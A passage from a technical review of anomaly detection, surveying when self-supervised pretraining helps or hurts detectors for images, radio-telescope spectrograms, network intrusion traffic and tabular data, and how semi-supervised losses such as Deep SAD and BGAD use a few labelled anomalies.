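| MAE | 0.781 | 0.731 |
| DINO | 0.971 | 0.939 |

Adapting MAE and DINO to normal data improved both but left a large gap between them. MAE's nearest neighbours tended to be images with similar colours, while DINO's showed similar objects. Reiss and colleagues suggest that reconstructing patches rewards local detail, which a network can capture well without grouping images by object. MAE does very well on standard benchmarks after fine-tuning, because labels can then reorganise the features, but a detector trained only on normal data has to use the distances between features as they are.

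The structure that images share may also be irrelevant to the anomaly. Reiss and colleagues used street scenes and other photographs containing vehicles as normal data and treated bicycles as the anomaly. DINO's AUROC was only 0.615 on whole photographs. Cropping each photograph to the object raised it to 0.734, which suggests that backgrounds and other objects accounted for much of the distance between images.

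Sometimes no single representation can suit every use. Reiss and colleagues imagine one company that wants to find new car models and another that wants to find unusual driving. An unfamiliar car driven normally is an anomaly for the first company, but flagging it would be a false alarm for the second. A model cannot learn from normal data alone which differences matter, so somebody has to supply that information.

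### How training for invariance can hide a rotated part

In contrastive learning, the choice of transformations determines which differences the network learns to ignore, because it is trained to treat two transformed views of an example as the same.

Suppose a camera on a production line photographs one metal part at a time, and every part should point left. The pretraining used random rotations. Let φ(x) be the representation of photograph x and R(x) the same photograph rotated. If training succeeds completely, then φ(R(x)) = φ(x), and any anomaly score s computed from the representation satisfies

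s(φ(R(x))) = s(φ(x)).

A part that points up therefore gets the same score as one that points left. The AUROC for rotated parts is 0.5, and neither a better scoring algorithm nor more photographs of correct parts can raise it.

In practice, networks lose only some of this information. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier on representations from a contrastive network to recognise which of four rotations had been applied to an image. Adding rotation to the pretraining transformations cut the classifier's accuracy from 61.1% to 43.3%, still above the 25% expected from guessing.

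How much information survives also depends on which layer the representation comes from. SimCLR applies its loss to the output of a small extra network, the projection head, which users discard after training. When Chen and colleagues included rotation in pretraining, a classifier could identify the rotation with 67.6% accuracy from the layer before the head, but with only 25.6% accuracy, practically chance, from the head's output. The layer before the head therefore retains information that the loss removes from the head's output.

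Even if information survives pretraining, it may be too faint for a detector that learns only from normal data. Suppose correct parts usually lie about 1 unit from their nearest neighbour, the threshold is 2, and rotation would otherwise move a part by 10 units. If pretraining shrinks this shift to 1 unit, the rotated part falls below the threshold. A classifier trained on labelled rotations could learn to amplify that shift, but a distance score gives it no more weight than any other small difference.

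The argument holds exactly for a photograph of a single part. If one component on a circuit board is turned, a network that ignores the orientation of the whole picture can still detect that the component is turned relative to the rest of the board. Small random crops weaken this ability, because some of them show the component alone.

Invariance is useful when the variation is harmless. If parts reach the camera at any angle, a network sensitive to rotation could raise false alarms on correct parts. Xiao and colleagues therefore proposed keeping several sets of features, each sensitive to one transformation and trained to ignore the others. When rotation was one of the transformations, this raised accuracy at recognising rotations from 61.1% to 65.2%, but slightly lowered accuracy at recognising objects, from 81.0% to 80.2%. A detector could then use the sets that suit its purpose, though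 its operator would still have to know which ones those are.

Invariance does not fully explain why contrastive learning works. *Feature Dropout* (2022) points out that researchers routinely alter hue and remove colour during pretraining, even for networks that must later identify birds by their colours. If the aim were to ignore colour, they could convert every image to grey. A transformation can evidently help a network learn other features without erasing the one it alters, so a list of the transformations used can suggest which features a network might miss, but cannot fully describe its blind spots.

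### Transformations as imitation anomalies

Other self-supervised detectors train the network to detect transformations instead of ignoring them. *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter* (Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu, 2022) tests three such detectors. One is a denoising autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct original images from altered ones. Another predicts which transformation an image has undergone, much like Golan and El-Yaniv's method. The third is a version of Deep SAD that treats altered normal images as labelled anomalies.

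The researchers ran 420 detection tasks. In 60, they created the anomalies by erasing a patch, flipping the image or inverting its colours, so they knew exactly how closely a training transformation resembled the anomaly. In the other 360, one class of images was normal and another was anomalous. The table gives average AUROCs for the denoising autoencoder on CIFAR-10 images.

| Transformation in training | Anomaly: erased patch | Anomaly: flipped | Anomaly: inverted colours | Anomaly: another class |
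|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase a patch | 0.974 | 0.593 | 0.654 | 0.604 |
| Flip | 0.771 | 0.865 | 0.772 | 0.691 |
| Invert colours | 0.746 | 0.663 | 0.970 | 0.690 |

For each kind of artificial anomaly, the matching transformation worked best with all three detectors. A poor match could be worse than using no transformation. When the anomalies were erased patches, nine of 13 transformations did significantly worse than a plain autoencoder, and only three did significantly better, all of which altered a small area of the image.

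Detection also depended on the size of the alteration. The erased patches in the test images averaged about a fifth of the image's width. Training with patches of that size improved detection, but training with patches at least three times as wide made it worse than a plain autoencoder's.

In one example of a good match, 6 was the normal digit and 9 was the anomaly. A plain autoencoder reconstructed both well and had an AUROC of 0.549. Training it to undo rotations raised this to 0.903. Because a rotated 6 looks like a 9, the trained network turned each 9 into a 6, and the large difference between input and output marked it as an anomaly.

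Rotation would have the opposite effect in contrastive pretraining, where it would teach the network that a 6 and a 9 are the same. Whether a transformation reveals or hides an anomaly therefore depends on how the pretext task uses it. The results of Yoo and colleagues measure only the first use, so they are not a guide to choosing contrastive views.

Flips and rotations helped most on the 360 tasks with real classes. For small industrial defects, Yoo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which cutting and pasting patches gave an average AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.731 for rotation. Hojjati and colleagues call defects of texture or edges "sensory" anomalies and objects of another class "semantic" anomalies. The two kinds seem to need different transformations.

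Using transformed normal data as imitation anomalies can also reproduce the bias that Ye and colleagues found with labelled anomalies. With aeroplanes as normal data and rotated aeroplanes as imitation anomalies, Deep SAD became better at detecting birds, frogs and deer but worse at detecting cars and trucks, which Deep SVDD had detected easily. Yoo and colleagues suggest that cars and trucks stand out from aeroplanes because their pictures show the ground, and that training on rotated aeroplanes shifted the detector's emphasis away from this difference.

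These results cast doubt on published comparisons. A researcher can try several transformations on the test data and report the best, but an operator without labelled anomalies cannot tell which one will work. Yoo and colleagues argue that such selection has exaggerated the field's progress. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) partly addresses the problem by adjusting the transformation until altered training images resemble a set of unlabelled images containing some anomalies. This method outperformed other label-free detectors across 41 tasks. However, the unlabelled set must already contain anomalies, so the method cannot prepare a detector for a kind that has yet to occur.

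### Pretraining on defects in other products

ADPretrain differs in what it trains the features to preserve. Yao, Luo and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining on everyday photographs does not teach a network to distinguish normal from abnormal, and that such photographs look unlike factory images. They pretrained on Real-IAD, a collection of 99,721 normal and 51,329 defective product images in which people had marked the defective areas. This pretraining is therefore supervised, but it builds on existing networks, most of which learned without manual labels. A detector for a new product still trains only on normal images of that product.

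ADPretrain first uses a frozen network to turn each area of an image into a feature vector. It then finds the most similar vector in a few normal reference images of the same product and subtracts it. The difference, called a residual feature, should be small for normal areas of any product. Scratches on a bottle and on a circuit board look different, but their residual features may be more similar.

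A small trainable network then processes the residuals. A contrastive term in its loss pushes normal and defective areas in different directions from the centre of the normal features. The choice of centre affects how similar two areas appear. If normal features are centred on (10, 0), a normal area at (10, 1) and a defect at (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 when measured from the origin. Measured from the centre, their similarity is −1 because they point in opposite directions.

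The other part of the loss concerns length. For a feature x, it uses

n(x) = √(‖x‖² + 1) − 1.

Training pulls normal features towards n below 0.4 and pushes defective ones out to 1.15. Defects beyond 1.15 add nothing to this part of the loss. This limit is meant to reduce overfitting to the defects in Real-IAD.

Yao, Luo and colleagues gave these features to five existing detectors, using five pretrained networks and five other industrial datasets. PatchCore, one of the detectors, stores features from normal images and scores new ones by their distance from the stored set. Its AUROCs with two of the networks were:

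| Dataset | CLIP-Base, original | CLIP-Base, ADPretrain | ImageBind, original | ImageBind, ADPretrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTecAD | 0.929 | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.989 |
| VisA | 0.812 | 0.925 | 0.914 | 0.948 |
| BTAD | 0.914 | 0.916 | 0.946 | 0.956 |
| MVTec3D | 0.650 | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.826 |
| MPDD | 0.805 | 0.906 | 0.926 | 0.948 |

AUROC rose in 111 of the 125 combinations and fell in 14, by at most 0.029. Half of the falls involved CFLOW, a detector that trains its own density model on the features. Gains tended to be larger where the original features had performed poorly, and some were larger still when normal images were scarce. With a tenth of the normal training images, PaDiM, which fits bell curves to the features, improved from 0.814 to 0.968 on MVTecAD.

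Subtraction alone produced nearly half the improvement in tests on VisA with ImageBind. PatchCore scored 0.916 with the original features, 0.929 with residuals and no further training, and 0.946 with the full method. PaDiM went from 0.926 to 0.939 to 0.954. The subtraction step needed only a few normal images for reference and no defective ones. Those references have to cover the product's harmless variation, because any normal pattern missing from them stays in the residual and can look like a defect.

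The labelled defects supplied the rest, which suggests that a large and varied set of anomalies can teach features that carry over to other products. The evidence that these features carry over to new kinds of defect is weaker, because some general types of defect, such as breakage, may occur in both Real-IAD and the test sets, even though the products differ. Yao, Luo and colleagues argue that the same type of defect looks different on different products, but they did not find a practical way to measure the overlap.

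Pretraining on the smaller MVTecAD instead of Real-IAD lowered PaDiM's AUROC on VisA from 0.956 to 0.930, only slightly above the 0.926 it had reached with the original features. Even Real-IAD was apparently too small to retrain a whole network safely. Training all of ImageBind's parameters instead of freezing them lowered PaDiM's AUROC on VisA to 0.813, well below its score before any of this training.

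## Where self-supervised pretraining has helped and where it has not

Most of the evidence that pretraining helps comes from photographs, where the pretraining data often contain objects much like the "anomalies". Results are mixed on telescope recordings, network traffic and tabular data, which are harder tests.

### Removing anomaly classes from telescope data

*The ROAD to discovery* (2023) describes an anomaly detector for LOFAR, a European radio telescope. The dataset contained about 7,050 spectrograms, which are images of signal strength by time and frequency. About 4,700 were normal, and the rest belonged to nine classes of anomaly. The largest class, in which the plane of the galaxy passed through the antenna's view, had 550 examples. The smallest, in which an amplifier was oscillating, had 56.

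The researchers cut each spectrogram into patches and pretrained a network to predict where one patch lay relative to another and to reconstruct both. They then fine-tuned the whole network on spectrograms labelled normal or anomalous, so the finished detector was supervised even though its pretraining used no labels.

To imitate unknown anomalies, they removed between one and seven randomly chosen classes from the training data, repeated this ten times, and tested on all the classes. They compared the pretrained detector with an ordinary supervised classifier using the F2 score,

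F2 = 5PD / (4P + D),

where P is the share of alarms that are real and D is the detection rate. This score favours detection. A detector that catches everything but is wrong in half its alarms scores 0.83, while one that catches half the anomalies with no false alarms scores 0.56. The supervised classifier's performance dropped by 5% to 18% when classes were missing, and the pretrained detector suffered much less.

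This result supports pretraining but does not isolate its effect, because the supervised classifier had to name the type of anomaly, while the pretrained detector only had to separate normal from anomalous. The test data also contained the known classes, so the drop does not measure the detection rate for the missing ones.

A better control is the same detector trained from random weights. The researchers tested this control with all classes present in training, in a system that combined the detector with the supervised classifier. The system labels a spectrogram an unknown anomaly if the detector flags it but the classifier classifies it as normal. The table shows F2 scores averaged over the normal class and the nine anomaly classes.

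| System | Average F2 |
|---|---|
| Supervised classifier alone | 0.881 |
| With a detector trained from random weights | 0.836 |
| With a detector pretrained on ImageNet photographs | 0.860 |
| With a detector pretrained on spectrograms | 0.889 |

Pretraining on spectrograms raised the score by 0.05 compared with starting from random weights, and much of the gain came from rare classes. For bursts of high noise, which had 88 examples, the score rose from 0.583 to 0.810, although both figures varied a lot between runs. Pretraining therefore helped when labels were scarce. The evidence that it helped with unknown classes is weaker, because the researchers did not repeat the missing-class test with the randomly initialised detector.

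Fine-tuning also mattered, because the most visible structure the pretrained network had learned was unrelated to faults. Before fine-tuning, the normal spectrograms formed two clusters, one for each of the telescope's frequency bands, and most anomalies lay close to normal data.

### A pretrained network for benign traffic

Claims that a self-supervised detector finds unseen attacks in network traffic need three checks: whether attack labels influenced any stage, whether whole attack families were absent from training, and whether identifiers such as addresses could reveal which traffic is an attack.

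Fürst, Levi and Steindl (2026), in *NetVAD*, come closest to passing all three. They started with netFound, a network of about 780 million parameters that other researchers had pretrained on traffic. They froze it and trained a variational autoencoder to reconstruct netFound's encodings of benign flows. A variational autoencoder compresses each input into a probability distribution instead of a fixed list of numbers. The reconstruction error is the anomaly score.

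Fürst and colleagues trained the autoencoder without any attacks, excluded addresses, ports, timestamps and message contents from its inputs, and tuned its settings on benign traffic alone. However, they used 2,000 labelled attack flows to set the threshold, choosing the value with the best F1 score (which weights precision and recall equally) among those giving at most 5% false positives. On test data from ToN-IoT, one of their two datasets, the false-positive rate was 5.02%, so the cap seems to have determined the threshold. Benign flows alone would probably have given nearly the same one.

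The main baseline was an isolation forest on the raw flow features, without netFound. Its false-positive rate on ToN-IoT was slightly higher, at 5.94%. The table gives detection rates for some of the attacks and the average over all attack classes in each dataset.

| Dataset | Attack | NetVAD | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToN-IoT | Network scanning | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| ToN-IoT | Cross-site scripting | 99.9% | 72.0% |
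| ToN-IoT | Denial of service | 80.0% | 62.0% |
| ToN-IoT | Interception between two machines | 93.7% | 53.5% |
| ToN-IoT | Average of nine classes | 96.5% | 85.5% |
| IoT-23 | Okiru botnet | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| IoT-23 | Commands to hijacked devices | 62.4% | 17.1% |
| IoT-23 | Port scan | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| IoT-23 | Average of eight classes | 75.3% | 44.0% |

These are strong results for unseen attacks, but 5% is a high false-positive rate. On a network with a million flows a day, it would mean about 50,000 false alarms daily. Zaro's tests used a 1% false-positive rate, so the detection rates are not comparable.

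The port scans in IoT-23 are single-packet flows with so little structure that the autoencoder reconstructs them easily, so NetVAD classifies them as normal. The scans in ToN-IoT came from noisier tools, and NetVAD caught nearly all of them. It also caught 99.9% of the malicious file downloads, but Fürst and colleagues list these among the attacks that evade detection because the F1 score for them was only 25.5%. The score was low because false alarms outnumbered these rare attacks.

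It is harder to judge how much of this is due to pretraining. With pretraining, the system's average F1 over attack classes was 95.9% on ToN-IoT and 47.6% on IoT-23. When Fürst and colleagues trained the whole system from random weights instead, it scored only 19.0% and 16.7%. But few operators without a pretrained network would train one this large from scratch, so the isolation forest on raw features is a more realistic alternative. It scored 88.9% on ToN-IoT and 17.5% on IoT-23, and the full method beat it by 7 and 30 percentage points.

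Whether pretrained features helped depended on the detector fitted to them. When the isolation forest used netFound's representations instead of raw features, its average F1 dropped to 54.0% on ToN-IoT and 14.0% on IoT-23. A one-class support vector machine improved with the same change, and its average F1 rose from 45.8% to 61.2% on ToN-IoT and from under 1% to 33.9% on IoT-23.

### Ninety combinations and a plain autoencoder

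*An Investigation into the Performance of Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Methods* (Fard, Schalau and Wunder, 2025) found no such benefit. Like contrastive methods, non-contrastive methods train a model to give two altered views of an example similar representations, but they do not push the representations of different examples apart. Fard and colleagues tested 90 combinations of five non-contrastive methods, three neural network designs and six ways of altering a flow. They trained each combination on benign flows only and scored new flows by how far their representations were from the benign average.

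For each method, the table shows the AUROC of combinations chosen for their good results. It also shows the AUROC of two baselines that need no pretext task.

| Detector | UNSW-NB15 | 5G-NIDD |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 0.704 | 0.775 |
| SimSiam | 0.762 | 0.724 |
| W-MSE | 0.756 | 0.756 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.764 | 0.925 |
| VICReg | 0.786 | 0.908 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.656 | 0.865 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.793 | 0.932 |

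The autoencoder leads the best self-supervised method by less than 0.01 on both datasets, well within the variation between runs. This tie is a poor result for pretraining, because the comparison favoured the self-supervised methods. Fard and colleagues could report the best of 18 combinations for each of them. They suspect that earlier studies exaggerated the benefit of pretraining by tuning their baselines too little.

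No attacks were in the training data, but labels still affected the evaluation. The researchers selected combinations by their detection results and used an "optimal" threshold for precision and detection rate. The choice of combination also affects AUROC, though the threshold does not. The researchers do not mention removing addresses or ports when they prepared the data, so these identifiers could have raised the scores. That would not explain the tie, because every method used the same data.

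The choice of alteration made a large difference. With one network design on UNSW-NB15, BYOL had an AUROC of 0.703 when the researchers added random noise to some features, but only 0.520 when they shuffled the features within a flow. Shuffling can put a packet count where the duration should be, so a network trained to produce similar outputs despite the shuffling has to discard much of the information about what each number measures.

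The scoring method may also have worsened the self-supervised methods' results, as Fard and colleagues acknowledge. If benign traffic consists of web browsing and file transfers, the average representation can lie between the two, where there are no benign flows, and an attack that falls there gets a very low anomaly score.

### Labels that enter after training

GraphIDS also trains on benign traffic only, but its evaluation relied much more on labelled attacks. Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Graph Representations for Network Intrusion Detection*, treat each machine as a point and each flow as a link between two points. One neural network summarises each flow together with neighbouring flows, and a second reconstructs these summaries in groups of up to 512. The two train together, so GraphIDS has no separate pretraining stage. Its main competitor, Anomal-E,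 pretrains its own summarising network on a contrastive task, then passes the summaries to a standard anomaly detector.

The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve. The two versions of each dataset come from the same recorded traffic but differ in how software grouped packets into flows and which features it calculated.

| Detector | UNSW-NB15, v2 | UNSW-NB15, v3 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, v2 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, v3 |
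|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomal-E | 0.749 | 0.903 | 0.929 | 0.256 |
| GraphIDS | 0.812 | 1.000 | 0.920 | 0.882 |
| GraphIDS with a simpler autoencoder | 0.786 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.846 |
| GraphIDS without the graph | 0.600 | 0.991 | 0.738 | 0.740 |

Training for detection from the start usually worked at least as well as separate pretraining, and far better on one dataset. Most of the benefit seems to come from using neighbouring flows, since replacing the elaborate autoencoder with a simple one changed little. Anomal-E's score fell from 0.929 to 0.256 on the same recorded traffic, which shows that a result from one version of one dataset can be misleading.

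Guerra and colleagues split the flows at random, keeping the same mix of attack types in each part, and then deleted the attacks from the training part. They kept the attacks in a labelled validation set, a tenth of the data, and used it to tune the settings, decide when to stop training and set the threshold. For the newer version of UNSW-NB15, that tenth contains nearly 13,000 attack flows.

GraphIDS was not trained directly on attacks, but the kinds of attack in the test had already influenced which version of the network was kept. This matters because Bouman and Heskes saw an autoencoder's blind spots disappear and return between passes through the training data. Labelled attacks make it possible to stop after a good pass, but an operator has no labels for a new attack. GraphIDS may well detect unseen families of attack, but this experiment did not hold any family out of both training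 and model selection.

Addresses could also have helped GraphIDS indirectly. It does not use them as features, but they determine which flows are neighbours. Fürst and colleagues note that in many intrusion datasets the attacks come from dedicated machines. If a machine does nothing but attack, its flows are surrounded by other attack flows, which makes them easier to recognise than an attack from an employee's hijacked laptop. The random split could inflate results further. El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026) report in *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* that intrusion detectors perform substantially worse under time-ordered splits or when tested on another dataset.

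Labels can enter even earlier. Guerra and colleagues found that Anomal-E's public code used attack labels to convert categories into numbers, and chose the final detector by its F1 score on the test data. For their own comparison, they stopped using labels in the conversion and chose the detector on validation data instead.

### What pretrained traffic models learn from

Other critiques concern models that read the bytes of encrypted traffic. Most of these models identify which application produced the traffic, so the results show what models can learn from pretraining on traffic, but they are not detection rates for attacks.

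Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, tested two self-supervised models, ET-BERT and YaTC, with and without addresses, ports and related fields. They fine-tuned each model on application labels from CSTNET, a collection of encrypted traffic. With the identifying fields, the average F1 over applications was 85% for ET-BERT and 93% for YaTC. Without them, it was 60% and 74%. Many applications had addresses and ports that no other application used, so a model could learn those instead of the application's behaviour.

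Hiding addresses does not remove every shortcut. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) gives the example of optional packet timestamps, which can identify particular mobile apps in one dataset but fail when a device randomises or disables them. The data split can also leak the answer. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) describes how a random split by packet can put packets from the same connection in both the training and test sets.

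ET-BERT's pretext task also has a shortcut. The model reads bytes in overlapping pairs, so the bytes a, b, c, d become ab, bc and cd. If training hides bc, the model can copy b from the first pair and c from the last, without learning how bytes depend on each other. Liu and colleagues built a version that reads single bytes, with the same network design and training schedule. With the pretrained network frozen and only a classifier trained on top, the average F1 rose from 11% to 49%.

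Encrypted bytes were almost independent of one another, as they should be with good encryption, while the readable parts of the traffic had clear patterns. In the CSTNET dataset, the first recorded packet of a connection can contain part of the unencrypted exchange that sets up encryption. Shuffling the contents of that packet cut accuracy from 90% to 61%, but shuffling the next four packets only cut it to 89%.

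Better pretraining did help on a second dataset, ISCX-Direct. Three earlier pretrained models had average F1 scores of 57% to 66%, below the 69% of tree-based classifiers that used expert-chosen features. AlignTraffic, a new model by Liu and colleagues that aligns two byte-level networks, reached 84%. But when Liu and colleagues gave the models single packets from CSTNET instead of the first five packets of a connection, AlignTraffic scored 25% and the tree-based classifiers 64%. Most single packets contain little except encrypted data, and the pretrained model no longer had the context it depended on.

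### Tables that are already good representations

Pretraining has failed most clearly on ordinary tables. Reiss and colleagues found that nearest neighbours on the original columns beat two self-supervised methods designed for tables. In *Understanding the limitations of self-supervised learning for tabular anomaly detection*, Mai, Davies and Griffin (2023) repeated the comparison with more pretext tasks and looked for the cause.

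The experiments used 26 public datasets. Each network was trained only on normal rows and chosen by its pretext loss on other normal rows. The tasks included predicting how a row had been rotated or shuffled, identifying or restoring replaced values, and several kinds of contrastive learning. The reported result for each task came from the design and loss function that detected anomalies best. Even with this advantage, no task beat nearest neighbours on the original data.

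One dataset has three columns describing more than 500,000 network connections, 0.4% of which are attacks. The detectors' median AUROC was 0.997 on the original columns. On features from a network trained to predict rotations, nearest neighbours scored only 0.718, while the isolation forest stayed at about 0.99. A classifier trained with attack labels on the same features still separated attacks from normal connections almost perfectly, so pretraining had kept the information about attacks but made them hard to detect by distance.

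Mai and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant directions that the network adds to the data. Suppose three original features each vary with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two normal flows is then about 6 on average. An attack that differs by 5 in one feature is at an average squared distance of about 31 from a normal flow, so it is easy to notice. If the network adds a direction in which all flows vary with a standard deviation of 20, both squared distances grow by about 800 on average, and the variation along that direction hides the difference of 25. Removing the new direction would make the attack visible again.

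Their experiments fit this explanation. They discarded the directions in which the pretrained features varied most and reran the detectors on the rest. Discarding the top 10% gave most of the improvement, and discarding more changed little. An operator could therefore try this without needing labelled anomalies to find the exact cut-off. But discarding directions mainly repairs damage done by the network, which can be avoided by using the original columns.

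The exceptions depended on the type of anomaly. Mai and colleagues kept the normal data and generated four kinds of artificial anomaly:

- Local anomalies, which spread more widely around the normal clusters, and clustered anomalies, which form displaced groups. Contrastive tasks beat the original columns on both.
- Dependency anomalies, which break the usual relationship between columns. Predicting rotations and recognising which values a program had replaced both beat the original columns here.
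- Global anomalies, which scatter across the range of the data. No pretext task beat the original columns, and the ranking of the tasks was closest to their ranking on the real datasets.

In network traffic, a dependency anomaly might be a flow whose duration and packet count are each ordinary but rarely occur together. A pretraining task that requires the model to learn how columns relate has an obvious use in detecting such flows. This partly supports the argument that pretraining can preserve information a classifier would discard, but the operator would have to know in advance that future anomalies will be of this kind.

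Most of the datasets were small, many with fewer than 10,000 rows, and Mai and colleagues accept that pretraining might do better on larger ones. The results of Fard and colleagues suggest that size is not the whole explanation. They also used tabular data, and pretraining did not beat a plain autoencoder on 5G-NIDD, which has over 470,000 benign flows. The tabular foundation models that did well in the tests by Yao, Hou and colleagues differ because they also use labelled anomalies.

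### When pretraining is worth trying

The form of the input explains much of the difference between these results. A pixel in a spectrogram or a byte in a packet means little by itself, so a network can gain a lot by learning how to combine them. In a table of flow features, an expert has already done much of this combining by calculating durations, counts and sizes. NetVAD is consistent with this explanation, because netFound reads the sequence of packets and bursts within a flow as well as the flow's totals.

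The pretraining data also need to resemble the data the detector will see. For the telescope, pretraining on spectrograms worked better than pretraining on ImageNet photographs, even though ImageNet is far larger. Similarity probably matters for network traffic too, but NetVAD's results come from one pretrained model and two datasets of connected devices, which is too little to show how similar the traffic must be.

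Even with a suitable representation, a detector needs a suitable anomaly score. The telescope researchers fine-tuned on labelled anomalies, and NetVAD trained a large autoencoder on top of the frozen network. Simpler scores sometimes did worse on pretrained features than on the original ones, so an operator who adds a pretrained network should keep a detector on the original features for comparison. Without labelled attacks, the operator can compare only the two detectors' false alarms, not how many new attacks each would catch.

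No pretext task can recover information that the input does not contain. For example, a detector that scores one flow at a time has no access to the rest of a port scan. Fürst and colleagues therefore plan to have their detector use information from many flows, as GraphIDS already does.

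## Using a few labelled anomalies without being limited to them

An operator with plenty of benign traffic and a few confirmed attacks can use those attacks to refine a description of normal data, but the detector can still overfit to them. Ye and colleagues found that training Deep SAD with shirts as labelled anomalies made it miss boots. The risk depends largely on how strongly training pushes labelled anomalies away from normal data, and on what the detector learns about regions with no recorded data.

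### Pulling normal data in and pushing anomalies out

In *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues point out that semi-supervised classifiers usually assume that similar examples belong to the same class. This assumption suits normal data, but two anomalies may have nothing in common except being abnormal. Their method, Deep SAD, therefore gathers normal data around one point and requires only that labelled anomalies lie far from it.

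Training starts with an autoencoder, whose compressing half becomes the network φ. The average output of φ over the training data becomes a fixed centre c. Training then adjusts φ to reduce

loss = [ Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + η Σ 1/‖φ(aⱼ) − c‖² ] / (n + m),

plus a penalty on large parameters. Here the xᵢ are n normal or unlabelled examples, the aⱼ are m labelled anomalies, and η sets how much the labels count. Without labelled anomalies, this is the loss of Deep SVDD.

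| Distance from c | Loss if normal | Loss if a labelled anomaly | Strength of the push on the anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The last column is the slope of the anomaly's loss. The loss pushes an anomaly very strongly when it is near the centre, but barely at all once it is ten units away. The loss does not specify a direction, so labelled anomalies can scatter.

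Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues also tried other losses for pushing labelled anomalies away from the normal data. Subtracting the squared distance rewards larger distances without limit, and training diverged. A hinge loss, which falls to zero once an anomaly is far enough away, was hard to optimise and performed worse. The inverse distance, which they used instead, is smooth and cannot fall below zero.

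The anomaly score of a new flow is its distance from c, so a new kind of attack can raise an alarm without resembling any labelled one. But the same network computes every distance, so training it to move labelled shirts away from c can also bring boots closer. The loss does not penalise this if the training data contain no boots.

### When labelled anomalies count for too little

*AnoOnly* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that Deep SAD already gives labelled anomalies too little weight, even though reducing their weight is the obvious response to that danger. The tests used five image and five text datasets in which 5% of examples were anomalies, and a tenth of the training anomalies were labelled. There were therefore about 199 other training examples for each labelled anomaly, and Deep SAD's standard setting gives every example the same weight.

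Zhou and colleagues removed the loss on normal data and kept only the loss that pushes labelled anomalies away from the centre. By itself this fails, because the network can minimise that loss by moving every example away from the centre. They prevented this with batch normalisation, which rescales each feature within a batch to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because nearly every example in a batch is normal, normal data stay near the centre, and an anomaly can score high only by differing from them.

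They made the same change to three other semi-supervised detectors. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the ten datasets.

| Detector | Original | Without the loss on normal data |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SAD | 0.654 | 0.850 |
| FEAWAD | 0.768 | 0.828 |
| PReNet | 0.824 | 0.847 |
| DevNet | 0.844 | 0.852 |

FEAWAD, PReNet and DevNet already compensate for scarce labels by showing the labelled anomalies repeatedly, and they gained much less than Deep SAD. This suggests that the balance of weights was the main problem. Another experiment suggests the same. Zhou and colleagues kept Deep SAD's loss on normal data but multiplied it by a millionth, which worked slightly better than deleting it. Normal data remained essential in both versions, since performance collapsed when fewer than a tenth of the normal examples were available. Without batch normalisation, the version with the loss deleted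 scored only 0.530.

Part of the gain may instead come from reducing the damage done by anomalies in the unlabelled data. The method treats all of these data as normal, but Zhou and colleagues' definition of the task allows some to be anomalies. The original loss would pull any such anomalies towards the centre, and weakening it would reduce that effect.

These results are compatible with those of Ye and colleagues. In the ten datasets, the labelled anomalies came from the same mixture as those in the test, whereas Ye and colleagues saw the worst losses on kinds of anomaly that had no labels. Zhou and colleagues report that their method also generalises well to unseen kinds, but the averages in the table mostly reflect performance on known ones. An operator who tunes η on known attacks will therefore tend to choose a high value, and should check it on an attack family kept out of training.

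### Pushing anomalies only past a margin

A high weight on labelled anomalies is less risky if training stops pushing an anomaly away once it is clearly outside the normal region. *Explicit Boundary Guided Semi-Push-Pull Contrastive Learning for Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses normal data alone to set the point where the pushing stops.

Their detector, BGAD, first trains a density model on the features of normal images. The model is an invertible network like Glow, and it gives each feature vector x a log-likelihood ℓ(x), which they rescale to run from −1 to 0. They then place a boundary b so that 1% of the normal training features fall below it. Labelled anomalies have no influence on b. In a further round of training, they keep the original density objective and add

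Σ max( b − ℓ(x), 0 ) over normal features + Σ max( ℓ(a) − (b − τ), 0 ) over anomalous features,

where τ is a margin, typically 0.1.

Suppose b is −0.3, so that anomalies should fall below −0.4. A normal feature at −0.2 adds nothing to the loss, and one at −0.35 adds 0.05. An anomalous feature at −0.25 adds 0.15, but one at −0.6 adds nothing, so the loss doesn't push it any lower. Only examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it add to the loss, so most of the learned density model can stay as it was.

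This is a type of hinge loss, which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues found hard to optimise. BGAD probably avoids this difficulty by learning the normal distribution before it sets the boundary, so the margin has a stable scale.

Yao, Li and colleagues tested the margin on MVTecAD, a set of photographs of industrial products. They trained on normal images and ten images of one type of defect, then tested only on other types. They compared BGAD with a normal-only version of the same network and with a version that used a conventional contrastive loss, which pushes anomalies much further away. The table shows the AUROC for whole images.

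| Product | No anomalies | Ten anomalies, full push | Ten anomalies, margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Metal nut | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Capsule | 0.941 | 0.868 | 0.988 |
| Screw | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.947 |
| Transistor | 0.984 | 0.933 | 0.994 |

On capsules, screws and transistors, training with ten labelled defects made the detector worse at finding other defects when the push was strong, but better when the push stopped at the margin. The network and the data were the same in both cases, so this is unusually direct evidence that the form of the loss matters. Yao, Li and colleagues think the full push makes the network give higher anomaly scores in general, including to normal features.

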